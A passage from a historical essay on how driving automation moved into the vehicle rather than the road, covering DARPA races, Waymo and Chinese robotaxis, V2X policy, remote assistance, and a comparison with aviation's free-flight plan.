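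Yet Bishop had opened the same workshop with a more basic question: "Is the infrastructure essential or simply a value-add?" He reasoned that if it was essential, government would have to bring highway agencies and carmakers together, because neither would move first; otherwise, it could wait for the car industry to deliver the products. Ulf Palmquist, who represented European carmakers, replied that there was no clear yes or no. Ashok Ramaswamy, a supplier's representative, thought magnets would be cheaper and more reliable than cameras for keeping a car in its lane, but saw problems with installing them nationwide. Min-Hong Han of Korea showed a video of a car with nobody in the front seats driving at 100 kilometers per hour among cars and trucks on a busy freeway.

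## How driving automation moved into the vehicle, 1998 to 2026

Bishop had asked in San Diego whether the infrastructure was essential or only an added value. Over the next three decades, carmakers and computer scientists worked on cars that needed nothing new from the road, while transportation agencies tried to connect cars with one another and with the roadside by radio. By late 2026, driverless taxis were providing hundreds of thousands of rides a week on ordinary American streets. By then the American radio program had lost more than half of its frequencies, but China was still building connected roads on a large scale.

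### Helping the driver

When the consortium closed, the U.S. Department of Transportation was already moving its research to the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative. The department's business plan, *Intelligent Vehicle Initiative* (2000), begins with crashes rather than congestion. More than 41,000 Americans died on the roads each year, and driver error was the main cause of about 90 percent of police-recorded crashes. Rear-end collisions made up 28 percent of crashes, intersection collisions 27 percent, and road departures 15 percent. The department estimated that systems addressing rear-end, lane-change and road-departure crashes could together prevent about 1.1 million crashes a year, or one in six.

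The plan left product development mainly to private companies. The department would define how well safety systems had to perform, test them and publish the results. The department also wanted to study systems in which vehicles and roadside equipment exchange messages. Intersections seemed a natural place for these, because a car's own sensors can't see around a corner.

Systems that warn a driver were central to the plan. No near-term plan included automatic control in an imminent crash, but within a few years carmakers began selling cars that brake by themselves. In 2024 the department adopted a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars from September 2029. Ward had proposed roughly this order in 1996, although the government reached the first step last.

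### Three races

The military gave full automation its next push. In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without a crew by 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, offered prize money to anyone whose vehicle could finish a long course with nobody on board and no remote control.

| Race | Course | First prize | Finalists | Finishers |
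|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | $1 million | 15 | None |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | $2 million | 23 | 5, four of them within the ten-hour limit |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | $2 million | 11 | 6 |

In the desert races, DARPA gave each team a file of satellite coordinates about two hours before the start. The file marked a corridor and set speed limits, but the vehicle still had to find the drivable ground and avoid rocks, ditches and fence posts. In 2004 the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little over 7 miles. Nineteen months later, all but one of the finalists went farther, and Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes.

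Stanley's engineers had a range problem like the one with the fallen ladder. The car's lasers could reliably map the ground only a little over 20 meters ahead, too short a distance for driving much above 25 miles per hour. The engineers used the lasers to train the camera system. The computer marked nearby ground that the lasers showed to be flat, learned what it looked like to the camera, and searched for similar ground farther ahead. It kept relearning as the surface changed, whereas ALVINN could relearn only while a person was driving.

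The 2007 race added traffic. Cars had to obey California's traffic laws, take turns at four-way stops, merge, park, and share the streets with one another and about 50 human-driven cars. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won at an average of about 14 miles per hour. Cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed, but both finished.

DARPA made the driving much easier by supplying a digital map of the streets, keeping pedestrians off the base and using no traffic lights. The races also couldn't show whether magnets in the road would help a car, because an army can't expect to find them in enemy roads. But the races did show that a car could find obstacles and take turns with other traffic using its own equipment, neither of which the 1995 trips had settled.

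### What had changed since 1995

Dickmanns and Pomerleau had cameras, modest computers and a good method for following a lane. Their successors had four more tools, and each solved a different problem.

**Lidar** measures distance with laser light. The sensor sends out a pulse and times its return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. A pulse that returns after 400 billionths of a second has hit something 60 meters away. Unlike Dickmanns's cameras, a lidar immediately measures the distance to any surface that reflects enough light, day or night, whether or not a programmer anticipated the object. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used a spinning lidar with 64 lasers, which took about a million measurements a second.

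Lidar did not fully solve the ladder problem. Beams spaced 0.4 degrees apart are about 42 centimeters apart at 60 meters, so they may miss a ladder lying flat until the car gets closer. Heavy rain and snow also reflect the light. A paper bag reflects a laser quite well, so the computer can't determine whether to brake from distance alone.

**Satellite positioning** told the car where it was. In 1995 the U.S. government was deliberately degrading the civilian signal, and a position could be wrong by 100 meters, or about 27 lane widths, which is why RALPH's designers used their receiver only to measure speed. The government stopped degrading the signal in May 2000. Under open sky, a receiver combined with ground-station corrections and the car's motion sensors can now locate the car to within a meter. It is much less reliable in city centers, where tall buildings block and reflect the signals.

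**Prior maps** filled that gap. Before a service opens, people drive sensor-equipped cars along every street and record the curbs, lanes, signs and traffic lights in three dimensions. Later, a taxi's computer compares its lidar measurements with the stored map, much as RALPH compared two sets of brightness totals, and finds the position that fits best, typically to within about 10 centimeters. The computer also uses the map to work out where to look for traffic lights, and anything the sensors detect that is not on the map is probably a vehicle, a person or a change to the road.

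**Machine learning** helped most with recognizing objects. By 2012, faster chips and a million labeled photographs had made networks much larger than ALVINN practical. In that year's main image-recognition contest, one such network made errors on about 15 percent of pictures, compared with 26 percent for the next best program. Engineers then trained networks on camera, radar and lidar data to distinguish a cyclist from a mailbox and to predict what a pedestrian at the curb would do next.

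The new systems depended on satellites and maps from outside the car, so they were less self-contained than the word "autonomous" suggests. But a company can make a map without digging up the pavement or asking a state to close a lane.

### From Google's project to driverless taxis

In 2009 Google started a self-driving project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley team, and hired engineers from several other DARPA teams. Google's founders challenged them to have a car complete ten 100-mile routes in California without a person intervening. The team finished the last route in 2010.

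Google's next idea was a product for freeways. In 2012 it lent cars to employees, who were supposed to watch the road while the car drove. Cameras in the cars recorded people doing many other things, and at least one fell asleep. Ward had listed this danger in 1996. Google concluded that it could not rely on a person to take over quickly, and decided to build cars that would never need a person to take over.

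This decision made the problem harder. A freeway assistant can return control to the driver in difficult moments, but a car with no one in the driver's seat must handle every situation itself, even if only by pulling over. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of Google's prototypes. The project became the company Waymo in 2016, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, where the streets are wide and snow is rare.

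Such a business could be fragile. In October 2023, another driver's car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a rival owned by GM. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit. GM, which had built Futurama and led the consortium, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

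### The services in 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It had reached 15 American cities by October and had provided 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Citing a report based on unnamed sources, Stumpf puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At that size, each car would provide about 18 rides a day.

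It is harder to tell whether the business makes sense. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports Waymo's results together with those of other young companies, and in the third quarter of 2026 these companies lost a combined $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million. Investors have so far been willing to fund Waymo, putting in $16 billion in February 2026, roughly fifty times the inflation-adjusted federal contribution planned for the whole consortium.

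The largest rivals are Chinese. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai had more than 1,100 robotaxis at the end of that year. WeRide began driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. In the United States, Tesla opened a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began removing them from some cars in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox offers rides in a vehicle without a steering wheel. Of these companies, Tesla has the most fully vehicle-based system, since its cars rely on cameras without lidar and, by its account, don't need detailed maps made in advance.

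The best safety evidence is about Waymo. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with police-recorded crashes of human drivers on similar streets. They adjusted the human figures for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, and 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse.

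Waymo has since updated its figures without a new journal article. Nusca reports that over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, the company counts 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Waymo's researchers chose the benchmark in both cases, but it would have to be very wrong for the difference to vanish.

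The mileage so far is too low to tell whether the cars prevent deaths as effectively as they prevent injuries. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash over the miles in the peer-reviewed study, and three or four over 270 million miles. The peer-reviewed study also covered only surface streets, so its results can't be applied to freeways.

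### The plan to connect every car

The infrastructure view survived the 1990s in a new form. Few officials still wanted to build walled lanes, but many expected that cars would need to communicate with each other and with the road. Radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or other road users is called V2X. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission, which manages the American airwaves, reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum for it.

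In the following decade, the Department of Transportation planned a national network called Vehicle Infrastructure Integration. Ferlis, who was working on the plan, describes a consortium of carmakers, ten state transportation departments and the federal department. The carmakers would put radios in all vehicles, and the states would put them along all major roads. A traffic signal could then warn a driver that it was unsafe to enter an intersection, and each car would anonymously report traffic and road conditions as it drove.

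Ferlis extended this into a forecast for 2050, in which every vehicle on major highways and city arteries could communicate with other vehicles and the roadside. Cars would follow each other so closely that two or three times as many would fit on a road, and a traffic management system would set their speed. A driver could ask the car for a trip to an aunt's house and get a reserved slot on an automated freeway at 3 p.m., for a toll of $8. The highway would admit only as many vehicles as it could handle.

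The article's forecast is still recognizably the location forecast of 1992, pushed back by about four decades. All of the cars would be connected, but only some would drive themselves. But the article also includes the possibility that computer vision might one day far exceed a human driver's performance, which could remove the need for separate lanes. The article appeared in the summer of 2007, and Boss won its race on the air base that November.

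### Experts change their minds before officials do

At a 2013 conference at Stanford covered by WardsAuto, a Department of Transportation program manager said that "the full benefits of automation can only be achieved through connectivity." Google's safety director, a former deputy head of the federal vehicle safety agency, replied that the company would use messages between vehicles if they were available, "but we don't need it." Many others at the conference agreed that automated cars could do without connections.

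European researchers at the same conference were running small driverless shuttles that did rely on the route, with sensors in both the shuttles and the lanes. The project's coordinator thought vehicles at higher speeds would need a segregated lane "to avoid surprises." Driverless pods already carried passengers on protected lanes at London's Heathrow Airport. A single operator controlled both the vehicles and the track, as in the bus yards the consortium had considered in 1997.

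In 2014 Steven Underwood, who had run the 1992 Delphi survey, published another in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*. He asked 20 experts for three rounds of forecasts and then put similar questions to people at two conferences.

| System | Panel's median date for first sale |
|---|---|
| Low-speed shuttle in pedestrian areas | 2016 |
| Freeway driving with a driver ready to take over | 2018 |
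| Freeway driving that can stop safely by itself | 2019 |
| Truck platoons, with drivers on board | 2020 |
| Highways and city streets, with a person in the driver's seat | 2025 |
| Full automation, such as a robotic taxi | 2030 |

The panel still expected automation to reach the easy roads first, with freeways six years ahead of city streets. Waymo instead opened on suburban streets in 2020 and did not carry paying passengers on freeways until November 2025. A driverless taxi that works only in some places didn't really fit any of the panel's categories. The panel's robotic taxi was supposed to drive everywhere, and no company had built one that could by December 2026.

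Most of the panel thought that messages between vehicles would add little to automation except for special uses such as platoons, because each new car would have better sensors of its own and radio would only provide a second source of information. They expected more from messages between vehicles and infrastructure, for example to help a car position itself where satellite signals fail. All but two thought ordinary cellular networks would be essential for delivering maps, warnings of ice or road works, and software updates. The panel forecast the location well, placing the connection in the existing phone network and leaving the driving to the car.

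In one of the survey's security recommendations, Underwood also suggested isolating the brakes and steering from the radio systems so that an attacker could not reach them. Underwood noted that this would leave V2X a limited role in automation.

### The rule that never came

Radio between vehicles, unlike radar, works only if both cars have it. If a share p of all cars have the equipment, the chance that both cars in a random encounter have it is p², or 1 percent when a tenth of cars are equipped and 25 percent when half are. Early buyers gain little, so supporters wanted the government to require the equipment.

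The government nearly required the radios in new cars. In 2014 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced a plan to do so. The University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014) reports the agency's estimate that the radios might prevent half a million crashes a year, and quotes Underwood's view that the investment in connected vehicles mattered because it would also make the public more comfortable with automation. GM said that year that it would sell a car with the radios within two years.

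The agency proposed a rule in December 2016. Even a strict rule would have spread the radios slowly, because Americans own about 280 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year. After five years of full compliance, about 29 percent of vehicles would have had a radio, and in about 8 percent of encounters between two vehicles, both would have had one. The agency formally withdrew the proposal in 2023.

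Carmakers had split between two incompatible radio standards, an older one related to Wi-Fi and a newer one based on cellular technology. After two decades, the band set aside for vehicles was still mostly empty. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission gave 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses and kept 30 for vehicles, which would have to move to the cellular standard. It adopted final rules for that change in 2024.

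American officials are still pursuing the idea. Under an August 2024 plan, the Department of Transportation aims to equip the whole National Highway System, the country's main roads, with V2X by 2036. Some states already use V2X to turn traffic lights green for buses and snowplows, and Volkswagen has sold cars in Europe that exchange hazard warnings since 2019. These uses help human drivers and public fleets and work even if only some cars take part, but no American driverless taxi service depends on them.

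### China builds the connected road

China is the strongest current case for the infrastructure view. In January 2024 five ministries invited cities to join pilots of "vehicle-road-cloud integration", and that July they selected 20 cities and groups of cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen. The pilots run through 2026.

The system has three parts:

1. Cameras, radar and sometimes lidar on poles at an intersection detect cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and a computer beside the road combines the results.
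2. A roadside radio sends passing vehicles this information and the timing of the traffic lights.
3. A city-wide computing platform, the "cloud", collects data from intersections and vehicles to manage traffic and warn of hazards.

In principle, a camera five meters above the street can alert a car to a child behind a parked bus before any on-board sensor could detect the child. Like RCA's buried loops, the camera also detects vehicles that carry no special equipment. This avoids part of the p² problem, because only the receiving car needs a radio.

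Local governments and state-owned companies pay for most of this equipment, some of them with government bonds. Beijing's 2024 plan covered about 6,050 intersections for 9.94 billion yuan, or about 1.6 million yuan ($230,000) each. The ministries also required every vehicle in the pilots to carry a radio that could receive the equipment's signals, and cities were to install these radios in half of the new vehicles in public fleets such as buses and taxis.

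Driverless fleets could use this network, but they don't rely on it. Baidu was one of its main promoters, and in 2021 it demonstrated a car driving with roadside sensors alone. Yet its taxis carry their own lidar, cameras and computers, and use information from the road only as a supplement. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have all taken their technology to the Gulf, where they can't expect a Chinese roadside network, so they have a strong reason to build cars that don't need one.

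The cities have published counts of poles, intersections and connected vehicles, but so far there is little good public evidence of how many crashes the network has prevented or how much it has improved traffic. The early users are largely human drivers, who see a countdown to the next green light on their screens. The pilot ends in 2026, which is probably too soon to show its long-term value. Roadside cameras could eventually make driverless cars safer, because on-board sensors have trouble with blind corners. But even where governments have paid for the smart road, companies have put everything a driverless taxi needs to drive in the taxi itself.

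### Where a driverless taxi may go

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. A human driver's license covers a whole country, but Waymo opens one area at a time. Before launching in Germany, it planned to map the streets and test with specialists at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

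An operational design domain serves some of the purpose of a fence. Engineers in the 1990s wanted to keep surprises away from the car, whereas Waymo avoids places with surprises its cars can't yet handle. This costs much less than a concrete barrier, and the company can do it alone. But it also lets more surprises through, because conditions inside the area keep changing.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Nobody was hurt at the construction site. Waymo had stopped freeway service in May after similar incidents, made changes and began restoring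 it in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). As of early December 2026, the country's largest driverless service runs on city streets while people drive on the freeways, the reverse of almost every forecast from the 1990s.

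Dickmanns's car had also failed at construction sites in 1995. Modern cars see far better, but a road crew can still make their maps wrong overnight. A message from the crew to the car would help, and this may be the best argument for V2X from the experience of the driverless services. The message could use the cars' existing cellular connections instead of a special radio network, but somebody would have to report every closure promptly and correctly.

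### Help from a distance

Remote assistance is advice or confirmation that people at a distance give to an automated vehicle. When a Waymo car can't resolve a situation, it sends a staff member its camera pictures and a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The staff member can answer or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's computer checks the suggestion against its own sensors and continues to steer and brake.

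*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 stops in California at which the remote team helped a car in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the need for help grew in proportion to the miles driven.

One request in 200 miles is a small part of the driving, and remote staff would react too slowly to do the rest. But the requests come mostly when the software is least sure what to do, so the service depends on remote staff more than their share of the miles suggests.

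A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed what happens when many automated cars encounter the same problem at once. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers, roughly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Human drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Residents filmed Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, in some cases with traffic backed up behind them.

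Waymo explained the failure three days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its software already treated dark signals as four-way stops, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. In some cases, though, a car would first request human confirmation that its choice was safe, a precaution Waymo had added when its fleet was small. These requests spiked during the power cut, the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for a response.

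This can happen quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the California fleet made a little over one request a minute on average. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people are on duty and each request takes two minutes. They can answer five a minute, which is plenty on a normal day. If a power cut raises the rate to eight a minute, the backlog grows by three every minute. After half an hour, 90 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 18 minutes to reach the front of the line. Any service that plans for the average will have this problem when its cars all get stuck for the same reason.

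Waymo paused the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then said it would give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures. The first change supplies information from outside the car but moves the decision to cross back into the car.

The account comes from Waymo, whose cars blocked the streets, so it may well present the failure favorably. Still, admitting that its own precaution helped cause the jam is against Waymo's interest, and the explanation fits the pictures of cars that stopped safely and then stayed where they were.

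### How autonomous is an autonomous vehicle?

In *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (2021), Chris Tennant and Jack Stilgoe, who study technology and society, question the word "autonomous". Drawing on 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others in the field, they argue that the idea of a self-sufficient robot driver hides the car's dependence on "attachments" such as maps, road markings, communication networks, the habits of other road users and the laws that govern them. They also argue that if the public doesn't see these attachments, it can't discuss who will have to maintain them or whose streets will have to change.

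They found three attitudes among the people who build the cars. One group saw attachments as a problem that enough data would solve, so that a car could eventually drive anywhere. A second accepted them as limits and planned to "solve the world one place at a time." The third wanted to simplify the road, for example by controlling where pedestrians cross or giving automated cars their own space. The engineers who designed the protected lanes of the 1990s would have belonged to this group. Waymo's growth from the suburbs of Phoenix to 15 cities in six years looks most like the second group's plan.

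Waymo and its rivals reply that the vehicle makes the driving decisions. Waymo says that its remote staff provide additional information and that its software controls the car at all times. This is convincing for steering, braking and keeping a distance, because the remote staff could not do these jobs fast enough and the road has no equipment to do them. Human drivers also use information from maps, road signs and traffic reports, and they are still the ones driving.

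The reply is weaker when a car has stopped and is waiting for confirmation, because a person's answer then largely determines whether it moves, even if the software does the steering. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Nusca that an empty driver's seat doesn't mean people are uninvolved, and that companies would earn more trust by being open about the system's limits.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the functions are separated:

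| Function | Who or what performs it in a driverless taxi | What it takes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the lane | Sensors and computer in the car | The company's map, satellites and ordinary road paint |
| Keeping distance | Sensors and computer in the car | Nothing |
| Detecting obstacles | Sensors and computer in the car | The map, which shows what is normally there |
| Coordinating with traffic | Computer in the car, by predicting what others will do | Traffic lights and traffic law |
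| Keeping surprises off the road | Highway crews and police, as before | Limits that the company and regulators set on where the car may go |
| Resolving unusual situations | Computer in the car, sometimes with remote advice | Staff, a cellular connection and news of closures |

Tennant and Stilgoe are right that the last column is nearly full, but the entries differ in how soon their loss would affect the car. If a driverless taxi loses its cellular connection during a trip, it can still stay in its lane, brake for a pedestrian and find a place to stop. A car in the Berkeley platoon could not have steered without its magnets.

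## Why the forecasts got the location wrong

Planners in the 1990s expected most automated cars to depend on equipment in the highway, as that platoon did, but almost no public road has that equipment. Many explanations sound plausible in hindsight, so a good one should also fit other products and places, including some where the equipment did end up in the surroundings.

### Equipment that works only in pairs

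An equipped lane is useless without equipped cars, and cars equipped only for that lane are useless without it. Suppose a highway agency would spend $4 million on a lane that is worth $10 million to the public if drivers equip their cars. Drivers would spend $2 million on equipment that is worth $6 million to them if the lane exists. The net results, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Drivers buy the equipment | Drivers don't buy |
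|---|---|---|
| Agency builds the lane | Agency +6, drivers +4 | Agency −4, drivers 0 |
| Agency doesn't build | Agency 0, drivers −2 | Both 0 |

Economists call this an assurance game. Both sides do best in the top left corner, but if they start in the bottom right, neither gains by moving first. An engineer who compares only finished systems will see the $10 million total gain and overlook the difficulty of getting both sides to move.

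If this is what stopped the automated highway, products that are useful to their first buyer should spread, and products that need someone else to buy or build a matching part should stall unless one organization controls both parts. This is largely what happened. Radar cruise control and emergency braking spread one car at a time, as Ward had argued they could, while platoon lanes and V2X radios stalled. Heathrow's pods and the WesTrack trucks did work, on tracks that belonged to their operators.

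But some paired technologies do get started. Electronic tolls need a reader at the booth and a tag in the car, and the Transportation Research Board committee described them in 1998 as already spreading widely. A toll authority owns the booths and can hand out the tags, and drivers without one can still pay cash.

China's experience is harder to explain by a lack of road infrastructure. Its pilot cities have connected roads, but driverless taxis there still don't rely on them.

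### Who benefits from a shorter gap

Highway agencies wanted automated cars to increase road capacity, but a driver who buys one gets very little of that benefit. Suppose an automated car in a queue at a bottleneck follows one second behind the next car instead of 1.5 seconds. It and every car behind it get through half a second sooner. If there are 1,000 cars behind it, their drivers save a little over eight minutes in total, while the buyer saves half a second.

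We would therefore expect drivers to pay for comfort and safety, and short gaps between vehicles to appear only where somebody collects the whole benefit. In a report for the Federal Highway Administration, Ward expected buyers to want safety and relief from constant braking and accelerating in heavy traffic. Ward described extra throughput as a benefit that "may or may not turn out to be important." Carmakers have since sold millions of cars with automatic braking and cruise control, but no one sells platooning to private drivers.

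Drivers do care about congestion, though. In December 1996, San Diego began selling solo drivers access to the carpool lanes on Interstate 15, the same lanes the consortium used for its demonstration eight months later. These drivers paid to avoid traffic, which the lanes let them do without magnets.

According to *‘Zero crashes, zero congestion, zero emissions’* (2021), Resilience's review of the historian Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, Norton thinks a decade of work on intelligent highways produced one workable remedy for congestion: automatic tolls at busy times or in crowded areas. He argues that American carmakers did not embrace this remedy because it doesn't encourage people to buy more cars. Forecasters who assumed that crowded cities would need automation were ignoring a much cheaper alternative.

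The mismatch between buyers and agencies is a good explanation for the missing platoon lanes. It explains less well why cars find their lane with cameras, because magnets in the road would also have made driving more comfortable.

### Cheaper sensors

The case for putting the intelligence in the road rested partly on what sensors and computers could do in 1993. According to Ferlis, planners also tended to treat perception as a single enormous problem. Ward took the more useful view in 1996 that engineers could copy one narrow ability of the eye and brain at a time. To keep a gap, for example, a car needs to know little more than the distance to the car ahead and to the few others that might move in between.

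Kurzweil's forecasts are a serious problem for the explanation that planners went wrong by treating computing costs as fixed. If that explanation is right, people who followed the trend in computing should have put the intelligence in the car. Dickmanns did, but Kurzweil, who built his forecasts on the exponential growth of computing power, still put the control sensors in the highway. Cheaper electronics also make roadside cameras cheaper, so a fall in prices doesn't by itself favor the vehicle.

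The number of miles that need equipment also matters. In the mid-1990s Americans had about 200 million vehicles and 4 million miles of road, or 50 vehicles per mile. If equipment in the road saved each owner $1,000 on sensors, a government could justify spending at most $50,000 a mile to equip every road. But only about 55,000 of those miles were freeway, roughly half the figure that Thorpe and colleagues used. With about 3,600 vehicles per mile of freeway, the same saving would justify up to $3.6 million a mile there. Even if sensor prices fell so far that owners saved only $100, the limit for freeways would be $360,000 a mile.

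This comparison favors equipment in the road because it assumes that every vehicle uses the equipped highways. Still, it shows that planners who considered only highways could have predicted a steep fall in sensor prices and still chosen magnets. The saving disappears when the owner needs on-board sensors anyway to drive on all the other roads.

### A small part of the road system

Urban Interstates carried nearly 15 percent of American traffic but had only 5 percent of the fatal crashes. Per mile driven, fatal crashes were more than three times as common on all other roads combined.

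The Transportation Research Board committee saw one way automated freeways could improve safety further, by attracting drivers from less safe roads. If the freeways drew 5 percent of the country's traffic and automation prevented 85 percent of crashes on them, the top of the precursor teams' range, the shift would prevent about 5 percent of fatal crashes, in addition to the 4 percent from automating existing traffic. But it would also increase traffic on urban Interstates by a third, and planners had wanted the new capacity to relieve congestion.

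The small share of crashes explains why safety officials did little to defend the program. It explains the error about location less well, because a small market can still justify special equipment. It also suggests that automation should have appeared first on other kinds of roads, and the record is mixed. Emergency braking works on most roads, and driverless taxis started on city streets. But GM's hands-free driving system, Super Cruise, worked only on mapped divided highways when it went on sale in 2017. The planners of the 1990s correctly predicted that car owners would first take their hands off the wheel on highways, but they were wrong that the highway would need new equipment.

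### Who asked the question

The Department of Transportation set the assumptions of the precursor studies and decided what kinds of organizations would be in the consortium. A consortium chosen this way was likely to compare kinds of equipped highway rather than propose automated driving without one.

People with other sponsors did tend to focus on the vehicle instead of the road. The vehicle safety agency studied devices in cars, and Carnegie Mellon's military sponsors wanted vehicles that could drive off-road. But sponsorship does not easily explain Kurzweil or GM. No highway agency chose Kurzweil, who may simply have absorbed the official view from what he read, and GM led the consortium even though it sold cars.

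According to Resilience's summary of Norton's broader history, carmakers, road builders and oil companies have promised a future without congestion since the 1930s, to win public money for roads and keep people buying cars. The emphasis later moved from "smart highways" to "smart cars", with much the same promises. These promises may well explain why forecasters were too optimistic in both periods, but because they changed so little, they can't explain why the intelligence ended up in the car.

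### Was the forecast really wrong?

The automated highway consortium had too little money, conflicting duties and a slow way of making decisions, and the department stopped funding it before the consortium could choose a design. These problems are enough to explain why the program ended in 1998, and some defenders of the automated highway would say it never got a fair trial. But the Transportation Research Board committee doubted that any reorganization would have made the mission more achievable.

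Bad management in one American consortium also can't explain why no other country opened automated lanes to the public. Japan and Europe had programs with different budgets and managers. The American failure may have discouraged the others, so the cases are not fully independent. But RCA and Ohio State had already failed to get guided roads built decades earlier, under different management.

A better defense is that the planners were right about what was feasible in 1995. Someone who needed hands-off driving on some highway by 2002 should have chosen magnets and barriers, because no camera system of the time could reliably distinguish a ladder from a paper bag. The weakness of this defense is that roads take a long time to change. If a state had chosen a design in 2002, opened its first lanes in 2008, and then waited 15 years for most drivers to buy equipped cars, it would have been 2023,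 three years after Waymo opened a driverless service to the public. Anyone forecasting where the intelligence will go has to consider what the alternatives will be when the equipment is in general use.

The forecast was also partly right, since driverless fleets do rely heavily on help from outside the vehicle. Most of that help comes either from infrastructure built for other users or from the fleet operator. Car companies could use existing satellites, cellular networks and lane paint without asking anyone to build them, and the operator controls the maps and remote staff as well as the cars. Forecasters in 1995 deserve some credit for saying that cars could not manage alone, but not for predicting control sensors in the pavement, which neither kind of help requires.

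### Free flight, an error in the opposite direction

The best-known aviation plan of 1995 was to move work from the ground into the aircraft. Controllers on the ground watch aircraft on radar and keep them apart by telling pilots when to turn, climb or descend. RTCA, a nonprofit group that advises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), proposed "free flight", in which pilots and airlines would choose their own routes, speeds and altitudes. Lopez reports in Flight International that controllers would intervene only to prevent accidents, and quotes a prediction that sometimes "separation assurance shifts to the cockpit."

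Each aircraft would find its position by satellite and broadcast it to the others, and a cockpit display would show the traffic. Every aircraft would have two imaginary zones around it, an inner protected zone that must never touch another aircraft's protected zone, and a much larger outer alert zone. Aircraft could maneuver freely until two alert zones touched, and then a pilot or controller would decide whether either aircraft had to change course.

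Unlike platoons, free flight had buyers in the airlines, which were its main supporters because direct routes and better winds save fuel. A NASA study put the possible savings at more than $1 billion a year. Satellites also located aircraft more precisely than radar. Europeans were more cautious. Roland Rawlings of Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic control in Europe, told Lopez's magazine that free flight would need large investments in aircraft equipment.

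Three decades later, controllers still keep airliners apart, although experiments in giving pilots that job were encouraging. Kaminski-Morrow and Learmount report that a Dutch aerospace laboratory tested pilots in a simulator and concluded that they could easily take over separation, even in dense traffic. Jan Terlouw, who ran the laboratory's air traffic department, said the responsibility should pass to pilots "sooner or later." Researchers were still proposing that change in 2025.

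The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel's report, argues for keeping authority on the ground. If two pilots and a controller can all decide how to resolve a conflict, they may lose time negotiating or choose incompatible maneuvers. In one simulation the panel cites, when pilots had the most authority, aircraft came too close more often and controllers had a poorer grasp of the traffic. This contradicts the Dutch result, but both come from simulators, so neither is conclusive.

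The panel's point about equipment is more convincing. In free flight, one aircraft without the equipment puts the others at risk. If 95 percent of aircraft are equipped and 15 are in the same area, the chance that all 15 are equipped is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent. An aircraft can't easily make up for another's missing equipment with its own sensors. Two airliners flying toward each other at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so a pilot who first sees the other aircraft 5 nautical miles away has less than 20 seconds before they meet.

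Free flight also had a bottleneck like the one at highway exits. In simulations, aircraft saved time on the way and then lost much of it in a queue near the airport. Under an early program that let airlines request better routes, several airlines sometimes asked for the same one and slowed each other down.

The plan was partly right. GAO's *National Airspace System* (1998), a report by the audit office of Congress, says that controllers would retain final authority under free flight. Aviation Today (2002) attributes the same position to the RTCA task force. People who expected routine separation to move to the cockpit were wrong. Route planning did move somewhat, and the FAA estimated that more direct routes were saving airlines over $40 million a year. Airliners also carry a device that warns of an imminent collision, and pilots may follow its instructions without waiting for a controller.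 The most urgent decisions are therefore made on board, as in Varaiya's layers.

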